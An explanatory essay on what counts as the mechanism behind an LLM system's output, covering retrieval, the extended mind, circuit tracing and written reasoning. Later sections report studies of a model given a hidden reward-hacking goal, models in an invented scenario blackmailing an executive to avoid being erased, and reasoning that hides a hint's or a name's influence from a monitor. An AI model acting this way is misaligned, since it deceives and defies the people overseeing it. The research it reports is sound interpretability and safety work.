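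The retrieved passage changes status between the first two columns only because they have different starting points; the physical facts are the same. When the phenomenon is the model's step from context to probabilities, the passage is part of the input and so lies outside the process. When the phenomenon is the system's step from question to reply, the passage comes in between, because the customer's question causes the harness to copy it into the context. If an engineer blocks the copying, the reply changes, and if she replaces the new passage returned by the search with the old one, the reply becomes "30 days".

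Whether a read-only database passes the two-way test depends on whether one considers its search or its stored text. The search passes, because it runs whenever a customer asks about returns and an engineer can block or override its result. The stored text influences the reply but does not change when the assistant answers, so somebody could argue that it is a background condition, like gravity. But the same argument would exclude the weights, which also affect the output and stay the same when the model runs. The weights are stable structures, like a bicycle's bottom bracket, and the activations are what respond in the experiments. Anyone who still counts the weights as components needs a reason other than the two-way test for excluding stored text. One possible reason for including a stored page is that the harness read it while producing this reply. That would include the old returns page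 and exclude the thousands of pages that no search returned.

A memory file is a document where a system saves notes for later. If the assistant records on Monday that a customer bought boots and reads the note on Thursday, Monday's exchange has changed the file and the file has changed Thursday's reply, so the file easily passes Craver's test. But if the phenomenon is only Thursday's reply, the assistant reads the file without changing it, and the file is in the same position as the database. *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* criticises readings of the test that look for dependence at a single moment. It prefers a reading on which two things keep influencing each other over time, which suits a file that the system both writes and reads.

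When the phenomenon is a single reply, the customer starts the process and is therefore outside the mechanism. In a longer exchange, each reply affects what she types next, and what she types affects the next reply. She is then a component of the mechanism by which the two sides settle the return. This does not make her a component of the shop's software, just as the second nerve cell is not part of the first. Krickel's objection applies in full here, since on these terms the mechanism of nearly any conversation would include both speakers.

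Power is an awkward case for the original test, which requires only some change in each direction. Cutting the supply stops the reply, and running the model increases the current that the chips draw, so a power supply inside the machine would seem to pass. It fails the second experiment in the revised test, because no increase in voltage makes the assistant answer "30" instead of "14". Kaplan treats the heart and lungs the same way. Stopping them stops a person recognising objects, but stimulating them doesn't change what the person recognises. The power supply might still qualify in an explanation of how fast the assistant replies, since chips can often run faster with more power.

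### Down, around and up

Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out that a mechanism usually produces its phenomenon only in the right circumstances, and that an explanation has to identify these circumstances as well as the components. For example, yeast ferments sugar when glucose and a molecule called ADP are available and oxygen is not. Such circumstances are often organised themselves, so that the original mechanism is a component of a larger one, as the heart is of the circulatory system.

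William Bechtel summarised the resulting view in the title of an article on psychology, "Looking down, around, and up". Looking down means breaking a mechanism into its parts and their operations, as a researcher does in the shop example when she isolates an attention head. Looking around means finding out how these are organised, such as which heads act first and which later ones use their output. Looking up means finding out how the surroundings, or a larger mechanism, affect the whole. Here the researcher asks how the passage got into the context and what the shop does to keep its pages current.

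On this view the levels do not compete, because each explains a different phenomenon and the lower ones do not replace the higher ones. Knowing how the head copies a number explains the model's probabilities, but not why the old number was there. The abstract of *Comments on William Bechtel's "Looking down, around, and up"* (2009) goes further and suggests that internal organisation can be so closely linked to external context that we have to consider both together. That could apply to a model whose developers trained it with a particular harness.

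Whether the extended-mechanism claim is true therefore depends on which phenomenon is being explained. One is why the model assigned a high probability to "30" given this context, which is what a study of how models A and B treat the same passage would examine. The mechanism for that is inside the model, and the page is an outside cause. The customer's complaint is about why the assistant told her that she had 30 days, and the mechanism for that includes at least the retrieval step and the passage it supplied. No experiment can settle whether the page is part of "the mechanism" until the people arguing about it have chosen which of these phenomena they want to explain.

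## Why do many researchers look for explanations inside the model?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability ask why a model gave the probabilities it did for a particular context, so they would look for the mechanism behind "30 days" inside the network. They have to discover this mechanism because engineers write the program that trains the network, not the procedure the trained network uses to answer a question about returns. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the researchers to a physicist who knows every particle and force and can move each atom at will. Researchers can read every weight and change any activation, yet they usually can't say how the network arrives at an answer.

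### Four conditions on an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

- It is model-level, which means that it explains the network's probabilities and leaves out the decoder, the search and the rest of the system.
- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network. A convenient fiction that helps people predict the output does not qualify.
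- It is causal-mechanistic, so it follows a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect. "The network copies figures because copying helps it predict text" gives a purpose and skips the steps.
- It is falsifiable, so an experiment could prove it wrong.

*Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), gives a looser definition: studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. This definition also limits the research to what happens inside the network.

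Only the first of the four conditions excludes the old returns page. The page exists, an engineer can test whether it matters by editing it, and someone with enough patience could trace every step from the page to the reply. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, and they see an opening for a new field that looks for causal-mechanistic explanations of whole systems. They consider the existing field's focus on models historically contingent, and it may be partly due to the field's origins. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, mechanistic interpretability began with vision models, and a network that labels pictures needs much less software around it than a shop assistant does.

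Model-level explanations have limits because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede, "only systems behave". One limit is that a feature inside the model may be just a pointer to a process elsewhere in the system. If the shop's model had an internal state that amounted to "look up the order", studying that state would not reveal how the order database finds a date.

### Matching the steps as well as the answer

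Two correct methods of long multiplication always give the same answer, so nobody can tell from the answers which one a pupil used. The same problem arises with networks, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish two standards. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match as well. Suppose an explanation implies activations $s_i(c)$ at layer *i* for a context *c*, while the model actually computes $x_i(c)$. The stricter standard is then

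$$s_i(c) \approx x_i(c) \quad \text{for every layer } i \text{ and every context } c \text{ in } D$$

where *D* is the set of contexts the explanation is supposed to cover.

Suppose that every test of the shop's assistant uses the old page. One researcher proposes that the model copies "30" from the passage, and another that it ignores the passage and gives the returns period that was most common in its training text. Both hypotheses predict "30 days" every time, but they predict different activations, because only the first requires information to move from the passage to the answer. Adding pages with unusual figures to *D* would distinguish these two hypotheses by their outputs, but it would not distinguish two algorithms that give the same output for every input.

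The standard can be hard to apply. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms for the same model. Both explanations looked valid but were inconsistent with each other. Researchers also have to decide how close a match the "≈" in the formula requires, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi say depends on the explanation's purpose. Somebody who has to guarantee that a model is safe needs a closer match than somebody who wants to steer it roughly.

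### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, give an internal explanation detailed enough to judge by this standard. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model would give the same output whether it worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or had memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in training.

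Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement model, which imitates the original's neurons with 30 million "features". Few features are active at any moment, and many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas. For the Dallas prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, discarded the weak contributions, and grouped related features by hand.

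The result was a circuit, a set of connected features that together carry out a task. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Features for "capital" activate a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital. This group and the "Texas" features both make "Austin" more likely. The researchers also found a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the memorised shortcut exists alongside the two-step route.

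All of this describes the replacement model, which might reach the same output by other means than the original. The researchers therefore intervened on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself:

| Intervention | Effect inside the model | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens; "say a capital" barely changes | Capitals of other states |
| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens; "Texas" barely changes | "Austin" loses support |
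| Inhibit "say a capital" | "Say Austin" loses support | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | "California" takes the place of "Texas" | "Sacramento" |

The researchers obtained the California features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Swapping in these features is the most convincing of the four interventions because the word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so a model that relied only on the memorised shortcut should have kept answering "Austin".

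The inhibition experiments are weaker evidence, because the researchers set features to a negative multiple of their original value. That pushes a feature below zero and probably outside its normal range, whereas the revised test for mutual manipulability requires the activity in an experiment to overlap with the activity in ordinary operation. But the researchers labelled and grouped the features before they measured any effects, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

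Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even in them the circuits capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic estimates that understanding the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human effort, and the context in the shop example, with its instructions, tool descriptions and retrieved passages, would be far longer. Outsiders also need a model's weights to repeat this work on it. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for tracing circuits in popular models whose weights anyone can download.

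The returns reply would also be a difficult case because the method takes the model's attention patterns as given and does not explain why information moved from one position to another. A circuit for "30 days" might connect the "30" in the answer to the "30" in the passage without showing what the interpretability researcher wanted to know, which is why the model used that passage despite, say, an old date beside it.

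Each circuit also describes only one prompt, because the attention patterns and the terms that correct the replacement model's errors change from prompt to prompt. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs, since they show that a mechanism operates in some contexts but do not guarantee that it operates in others. The explanation of "Austin" includes something from the context, because the "Dallas" features are active only when a prompt mentions Dallas or something related to it.

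### What knowledge of the inside is good for

A shop owner might reasonably ask why anyone should spend hours on a sentence about Dallas when editing a page takes a minute. One answer is that the old page affected models A and B differently, which only a difference between the networks could explain. Experiments with documents that contradict a model's stored knowledge raise the same issue. Still, someone could explain the difference between A and B by how the developers trained them, without first finding the circuits responsible.

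Researchers also look inside the model because testing covers very few of the inputs it could receive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible 20-token prompts. A tester has to hope that the untested prompts resemble the ones she tried, while someone who knows what rule the network follows could work out how it would respond to some of them.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) collects evidence that networks do have such general structure. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in indirect descriptions and in pictures. Only that bridge triggers its strongest responses. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model brought up the bridge in reply to unrelated questions, including one about the highest-calorie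 food at McDonald's.

Beckmann and Queloz also cite grokking, the sudden shift from memorising examples to handling new ones. Measures of a network's internal complexity often fall during this shift, as one would expect if the network had replaced a long list of cases with a shorter rule. They acknowledge a debate about whether sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features, always find the ones a network uses. Some features also fail to generalise beyond the tool's training data, so a feature that worked on every example in a study could still mislead someone about the next input.

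Internal methods might also reveal how a model is disposed to behave before anyone deploys it. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model whose developers had deliberately given it the hidden goal of getting high scores from reward models, the networks that rate answers during training, by exploiting their known biases. One supposed bias favoured poems with an extra rhyme about the poem itself, and another favoured telling users to ring the emergency services when a conversation touched on the law.

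Features related to these biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, including ones where no bias was relevant. When the researchers suppressed the features, the probability of an unrequested rhyme fell from about 48% to about 12%. In a conversation about law schools, the share of 50 sampled continuations that mentioned the emergency number fell from 42% to 6%.

Someone who tested this model with geography questions might have seen nothing odd, even though the features would have been active the whole time. But the researchers knew about the goal before they looked. Lindsey and colleagues warn against exaggerating how ready the method is for safety audits, since it would very probably miss important computations. They say that finding no problem should only slightly reduce suspicion that a model is dangerous.

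A disposition also needs the right circumstances to affect behaviour. Before launch, the shop could in principle learn from the model that it treats undated passages as reliable, but not that staff would leave the old page in the document store.

### Does it matter where the tokens came from?

These are reasons for having internal explanations, and they leave room for external ones. There is also an argument that would leave no such room if it worked. It starts from the fact that the same weights and the same tokens always give the same probabilities, apart from rounding. It makes no difference whether the sentence about 30 days came from the search, from a customer who pasted it in, or from an engineer who typed it as a test. Writing *o* for the origin of the tokens:

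$$p(y \mid \theta, c, o) = p(y \mid \theta, c)$$

Philosophers say that the weights θ and the context *c* "screen off" the text's origin from the next token. Anyone who knows the weights and the context learns nothing more about the next token's probabilities by finding out where the text came from. By this argument, the document store, the search index and the forgetful staff do not belong in the explanation.

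The equation is correct. A context often contains labels that mark some text as the user's and some as a tool's, and a model may well treat the two differently. But the labels are also tokens, so a false label affects the probabilities just as a true one would. Outside sources can therefore affect a model's next-token probabilities only through the context. This does not hold for a whole system, because a harness might require a person's approval before acting on text from a web page but not before acting on the same words typed by the user.

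However, the equation doesn't show that the weights suffice, because *c* appears on both sides of it. Screening off a distant cause also doesn't make it irrelevant. Once we know how much smoke has reached a smoke alarm, knowing whether it came from toast or a burning sofa doesn't help us predict whether the alarm will sound, but the toast still set it off. In a simple causal chain, later causes always screen off earlier ones. The weights screen off the training text in this way, but few people would conclude that training doesn't help explain why a network copies figures.

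Holding the context fixed hides what the document store does, because the store acts by changing the context. To find its effect, we have to change the store and let the context change with it. If *s* is the state to which somebody has set the store, then

$$P(y \mid s) = \sum_c p(y \mid \theta, c)\,P(c \mid s)$$

Model A outputs "30 days" with a probability of 0.95 when it gets the old page and 0.05 when it gets the new one. If the search returns the old page in 80% of runs while both pages are in the store, the overall probability of "30 days" is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. After the staff delete the old page, the probability falls to 0.05. Deleting a page from the store therefore removes most of the wrong answers, even though the context screens off the store in every run.

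The origin also matters to anyone who wants to keep this from happening again. The tokens, activations and circuit could all be the same whether a competitor planted the sentence about 30 days or the staff forgot to delete a page, but the shop would need to respond quite differently in each case.

### Studying feathers to understand flight

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object on other grounds to research that looks inside networks for beliefs, desires and intentions. These researchers typically list the properties a belief should have, then search for an internal state with those properties. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to label sentences as true or false from the model's activations alone. If the probe does well, they infer that the model represents truth.

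Friedman and Duede argue that the same evidence fits states other than belief equally well. People sometimes accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer might when she plans a defence on the assumption that her client is innocent. Acceptance varies with what is at stake, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across settings. Researchers therefore have to vary both the stakes and the evidence to tell the two apart, and a probe trained on isolated sentences is too crude for this.

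Many researchers look inside the model because they follow the example of neuroscience. In 2017 Krakauer and colleagues criticised their field for concentrating on neural circuits at the expense of behaviour. They doubted that anyone would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. In a more detailed example, they described fish that sense objects through weak electric fields. Researchers had mapped the fishes' responses by applying electrical signals to the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such broad signals mostly resemble communication from other fish, while prey produces narrow ones. Experiments with narrow signals then revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier work had missed.

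Friedman and Duede call the corresponding problem for language models the ecological critique. They regard a conversation as the model's environment and name four dimensions along which researchers should vary it:

- the weights and the standing instructions, which developers can change by further training or rewriting;
- the prompts, from requests for information to attempts to get round the model's safeguards;
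- the tools available to the model, such as a search engine or email;
- the conversation history that remains in the context window.

This use of "context" covers more than the tokens the model reads. It even includes the weights, since they help shape the conversation that an observer sees.

Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated the topic or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted significantly. The weights did not change, so they cannot explain the shift.

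Defenders of internal methods can reasonably reply that Friedman and Duede grant that internal work is worth pursuing, and deny only that it provides the whole explanation or even the largest part. Lewontin's example of one man laying bricks while another mixes the mortar is a reason to be wary of asking which part is largest, since there is no sensible way to measure how much of the wall each man built.

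Researchers can also vary the environment and record activations at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues did this on a small scale when they replaced Dallas with Oakland in a prompt. Others could compare a model's features before and after a debate about plastics, or check whether a supposed belief changes when only the stakes change. The electric fish research supports this combination, because its researchers learned which signal to use by watching the fish hunt, then used that signal to find a mechanism inside the fish.

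Researchers also have trouble using behavioural studies to predict what a model will do in untested settings. Friedman and Duede accept that behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another, and they welcome the caution this requires. A researcher who knew the mechanism would have at least some basis for predicting when the behaviour will carry over.

This reply is still mostly a plan, because a method that takes hours to analyse a few dozen words cannot yet follow a model through many long conversations with different tools and histories. For now, researchers will have to rely mostly on behavioural tests for that. And if a researcher explains a change in a model's answers by varying the conversation and tracking the features, the explanation includes the conversation as well as the network.

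## Can a database, a tool or written reasoning be part of the mechanism?

If we want to explain how the shop's system got from a customer's question to its reply, the retrieved returns page passes the test for a component of the mechanism. Some people will still feel that the system uses the page but that the page isn't part of it. Philosophers have had much the same disagreement about people and their notebooks since the 1990s.

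### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, defended what they called active externalism, the view that things outside the body can be part of a person's mind because of the active role they play in the person's thinking. Their best-known example is Otto, who has mild Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook that he always carries. Otto hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, reads in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address and goes. Clark and Chalmers hold that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she consulted her memory. They argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

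The philosopher Brie Gertler separates two claims in this argument. The first is that a device such as a calculator can be part of the system a person thinks with, if she always carries it and regularly uses it. The second, which Gertler considers more contentious, is that a particular belief can be outside the believer's brain. The first claim is more useful for language models, because a search index can help produce a reply whether or not anything in the system has beliefs.

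Adams and Aizawa open their criticism in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 "because it was coupled to the mathematician." Two things are coupled when they interact closely, as a pencil does with the person writing. They complain that Clark makes everything depend on this interaction and ignores what goes on inside the pencil. The mistake, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, is to infer that something is part of a process from the fact that it is coupled to that process. Kaplan made the same point with the toaster and its generator.

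Defenders of the extended mind reply that they never said the pencil thinks, just as a single neuron doesn't think but is part of a brain that does. They add that the parts of any mechanism are coupled to one another, so excluding something because it is coupled would be just as fallacious. Coupling alone therefore doesn't show whether something is part of the mechanism, and someone who wants to include the notebook or the returns page needs a further reason. Craver's two-way test and its successor were attempts to supply one. In *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited*, Aizawa acknowledges that most people in the debate now recognise the simplest coupling arguments as fallacious, but he thinks defenders underestimate how often they still rely on such arguments.

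Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, describes Adams and Aizawa's second criticism, that defenders have no "mark of the cognitive", meaning a feature that distinguishes thinking from other processes. Without one, it is hard to say whether Otto's page-turning counts as thinking. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, suggest that anyone who dislikes calling a language model's retrieval a cognitive process can call it an extended computational process instead, which changes very little of the argument. They note that philosophers have applied the same idea to how bluefin tuna swim and how certain insects digest food. The computational description seems right for the shop's assistant, since we can ask which parts produced "30 days" without a theory of thinking.

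### Digital Andy

The Clark in this trio is the same Clark as in the 1998 paper, and their system answers questions about his philosophy. Smart and colleagues collected 58 of his publications (7 books, 34 journal articles and 17 contributions to edited works), totalling about 980,000 words. They split the text in two ways, into 7,931 paragraphs and into 1,086 longer sections. A separate network converted each passage into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings.

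When somebody asks a question, an application converts it into the same kind of list and finds the closest passages. It then sends OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a prompt containing 20 paragraphs or 5 sections, the question, and an instruction to use the retrieved information. Smart and colleagues call the model together with the retrieved text Digital Andy. They didn't change any weights.

The same model answered 20 questions under four conditions. Two conditions used different kinds of retrieval, both with an instruction to impersonate Clark. The other two had no retrieval. One kept that instruction, and the other used ChatGPT's default, "You are a helpful assistant." The two kinds of retrieval did about equally well across the 20 questions, but differed on a question about Clark's cat, Lolo.

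| Condition | "What is wideware?" (a term of Clark's) | "Who is Otto?" | Clark's cat, Lolo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of paragraphs | Consistent with Clark's usage | The man with the notebook | Correct |
| Retrieval of sections | Consistent with Clark's usage | The man with the notebook | No sign that Clark had a cat |
| No retrieval, default instruction | Unfamiliar with the term | A remark about a Germanic name | No sign that Clark had a cat |
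| No retrieval, told to impersonate Clark | Correct | Correct | No sign that Clark had a cat |

The evaluation was informal. Smart and colleagues judged the answers themselves and used only the first answer to each question, from a single batch in December 2023. Another run might have given different answers.

The comparisons are still useful because every row used the same weights. The first two rows also used the same documents, so neither the weights nor the documents can explain why only one condition found the cat. According to the application's retrieval record, the top-ranked paragraph mentioned Lolo, but none of the retrieved sections did. Smart and colleagues think that the list of numbers for a long section blurs details such as the cat's name. The explanation is therefore how somebody divided the text, not anything in the model or Clark's books.

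The last two rows differ only in their instructions. If the difference in their results wasn't chance, the instruction explains why the model produced what it had learned about Otto in one condition and not the other.

### The redundancy problem

The good answers without retrieval weaken the comparison with Otto. He presumably has the museum's address only in his notebook, whereas GPT-3.5 had evidently learned some of Clark's philosophy in training. If the model could have answered without the database, the database isn't obviously part of its memory. Smart and colleagues call this the redundancy problem.

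They respond with a case in which Inga has a notebook too. She could remember the address, but she looks it up and acts on what she reads. The notebook then guides her action in the same way as Otto's guides his. Similarly, a person who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper is using the paper even if she could have done it in her head. An external route can be part of the mechanism even when an internal one was available, as long as the system used the external one. If Inga reads the notebook but ignores it, the notebook isn't part of the mechanism.

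Smart and colleagues offer two signs that the model used the retrieved passages. It occasionally mentioned that it was using retrieved information, although the prompt told it not to. Retrieval also improved its answer on the Dark Room Problem, a puzzle for the theory that the brain works by predicting its input. Without retrieval, the model impersonating Clark failed to connect the puzzle with that theory, although Clark has written a lot about it.

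The Lolo answer is better evidence than either, since the model showed no knowledge of the cat without the paragraph. Renaming the cat in the stored paragraph and asking again would give stronger evidence still, just as a returns page with a period of 17 days would be more revealing than one with 30. Smart and colleagues also note that their store overlaps with what the model had learned only because of the author they chose. A store of unpublished work would avoid this overlap.

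### The agency problem

Otto decides to open his notebook, but GPT-3.5 didn't start any search, because the application had retrieved the passages before it called the model. The application accepts the question, searches the database, sends the prompt and displays the answer. Smart and colleagues therefore ask why anyone should regard the application as part of the model's extended machinery, when the model could equally be regarded as part of the application's.

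Smart and colleagues put a version of this worry to Digital Andy itself, using a story in which someone called George looks things up for Otto. It replied that Otto's mind could still be extended. They were not persuaded, because George would be responding to Otto's requests or anticipating his needs, whereas the application does neither for the model. They conclude that Digital Andy isn't an extended system. In a footnote, they attribute this view to Smart, the lead author, and say that the three of them disagree about how important the agency problem is.

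The verdict applies to one design, and Smart and colleagues describe newer systems that search only when the model's own token probabilities suggest that an answer from its stored knowledge would be poor. This removes the agency problem, since something in the model now prompts the search. It also eases the redundancy problem, because the search runs only when stored knowledge is likely to fall short. They say much the same of models that call a calculator or search the web without being explicitly told to. OpenAI's Codex is one such system.

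The agency problem matters for deciding whose memory the database is, but much less for explaining a reply. Suppose the shop's harness always searches before it calls the model, while a rival shop's model has to request a search. In both shops, the search comes between the customer's question and the reply, and replacing the old page with the new one would change the reply. The shops differ in why the search happened. The code explains the first shop's search, but the weights partly explain the rival's, because another model given the same question might not have requested one.

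### Why writing steps down helps

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. They read this text back as they go, much as Otto reads his notebook. Because the model itself produced the text, the agency problem doesn't arise. There is also a mathematical argument that, for some problems, the text isn't redundant.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers. To produce one token, a transformer passes information through those layers once, in sequence, however long the problem is. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives the intuition that, without written steps, the network's depth limits how many computations it can perform one after another, and that writing *T* intermediate tokens raises this limit to *T*.

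For example, a prompt might describe five different cups in a row, list *n* swaps, and ask for the final order. A person would keep track of the order after each swap. A network that has to answer at once can't do this if there are more swaps than layers, although a cleverer method might handle many swaps in parallel. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) cites earlier proofs that transformers without written steps can solve only problems in the class TC<sup>0</sup>, roughly those that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that the cup problem is outside this class.

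Merrill and Sabharwal study the same token-by-token loop that runs in the shop's assistant, but without tools or random draws. Let CoT(*t*(*n*)) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing *t*(*n*) tokens before it answers, where *n* is the length of the input. Let TIME(*t*(*n*)) be the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about *t*(*n*) steps. Their main positive result is that

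$$\text{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \text{CoT}(t(n))$$

A transformer that writes *t* tokens can do whatever the machine does in about *t* steps. In the proof, each token stands for one step of the machine. The tokens serve as the machine's memory, because the network uses attention to look up what the machine last wrote in a given place.

How much the transformer gains depends on how much it writes:

| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can compute |
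|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About *n* | Anything that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, including the cups |
| Any fixed power of *n* (*n*², *n*³ and so on, all taken together) | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine solves in polynomial time |

The result for log *n* tokens comes from *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), which tightened a limit that Merrill and Sabharwal had found. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on its written reasoning can simulate any Turing machine.

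The positive results assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard design. They show only that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them. They concern what happens as inputs get longer, so they can't show that a particular model needed its written reasoning to answer a particular question. A question about returning boots, for example, surely doesn't require it.

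Still, for a long list of swaps, an explanation that covers only the network's final pass would leave out most of the computation. A defender of the weights-only claim could reply that the network wrote the notes, so an internal explanation can cover every pass. However, the decoder picks a token between passes. If it picks at random, two runs with the same question and weights can produce different notes and different answers, and the weights can't explain that difference. The text records which token was picked each time, and the later passes depend on it. In slides for a 2026 talk, Macar and colleagues compare the written reasoning of such a model to the activations in a single pass.

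### Changing the reasoning

To find out what a model's notes did, researchers change the text and see whether the answer changes, since a theorem can establish only what notes could do. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Anchors* with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek. They chose 10 difficult mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time and generated one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences.

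At each sentence, they had the model start again from that point 100 times. Sometimes it wrote much the same sentence, and sometimes it wrote one with a different meaning. They defined the importance of a sentence $S_i$ as

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here *A* is the final answer when the sentence stays, and *A′* is the final answer when a sentence $T_i$ with a different meaning replaces it. $D_{KL}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical.

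Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt were more important on this measure than sentences that recalled a fact or performed a calculation. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, instead ranks calculations highest. Bogdan and colleagues explain that the answer may depend on a calculation that an earlier plan had already made inevitable.

One problem asked how many binary digits there are in the base-16 number 66666. The model began by multiplying five digits by four bits, which gives 20. In its thirteenth sentence it switched to converting the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Later it found that the two answers differed because the first calculation included a leading zero.

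The same study also found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, often ones that state plans or express doubt. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen heads. The written sentences therefore seem to affect the answer through particular parts of the network, so tracing the text and tracing the activations are two ways of studying the same process. However, the evidence comes mainly from 20 solutions by one model, and Bogdan and colleagues call the work preliminary.

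Deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning often has little effect because the model writes the same idea again a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled until the idea no longer reappeared, and counted the attempts. They tested this on an invented scenario in which a company's AI assistant learns from emails that an executive will erase it at five o'clock and that he is having an affair. They took 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and resampled every sentence 100 times.

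The reasoning included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Removing them took one to four attempts and hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail or anything else (the divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003), even though a reader would naturally take them as the motive. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a greater effect. Macar and colleagues don't claim to have shown that self-preservation plays no part, since a model might have some internal state that the sentences don't reflect.

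The researchers also compared ways of inserting a sentence. Sentences written by hand or copied from other models or contexts barely changed the rate of blackmail. When the researchers resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the desired meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases blackmail stopped completely. Earlier studies that edited reasoning by hand may therefore have underestimated how much the reasoning matters. Craver and colleagues' revised test similarly requires that the activity in an experiment resemble the activity in normal operation.

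This type of research is spreading. *Global CoT Analysis*, which follows on from both studies, describes a shift from explaining a single pass through the network to explaining behaviour across hundreds of passes.

### When the reasoning leaves out the cause

A sentence can affect an answer without accurately describing what the answer depended on. An accurate sentence can also have little effect. Macar and colleagues found that when a model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", its final answer was no 99% of the time, yet the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

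*Reasoning for No Reason* reports an experiment in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints swayed the models, but the models often did not mention them in their written reasoning. One might conclude that some other process, not the written reasoning, produced the answers.

Macar and colleagues tested this by moving the reasoning to a prompt without the hint. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model questions with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where (B) was wrong. They asked each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without, and kept 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they picked one piece of reasoning that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the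 hint and had the model continue 100 times from the first sentence of that reasoning, 100 times from the first two sentences, and so on.

The more of the reasoning Macar and colleagues transplanted, the more often the model gave the professor's answer, even though the prompt no longer mentioned the professor. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Across all their examples, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. They call this nudged reasoning. The hint affects which facts the model recalls and whether it goes back to check, and each small choice makes the wrong answer a little more likely.

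So the text carried the hint's influence without mentioning the hint. It may contain no false sentence for a monitor to catch. Because the researchers chose questions where the hint worked and reasoning that left it out, the 40 examples don't show how common such cases are. Other work they cite found that hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time.

They found a similar pattern with job applications. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, had to decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, and the researchers changed only the name on each of eight résumés to suggest a different sex and ethnicity. Models almost never mention such biases in their reasoning. But the name affected how often different considerations came up in the reasoning, and these differences correlated weakly (0.25) with how far each consideration pushed the model towards an interview. On average, differences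 in the sentences accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions between names typical of Black women and names typical of white men. This figure is weaker evidence than the transplants, because it comes from a regression and was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

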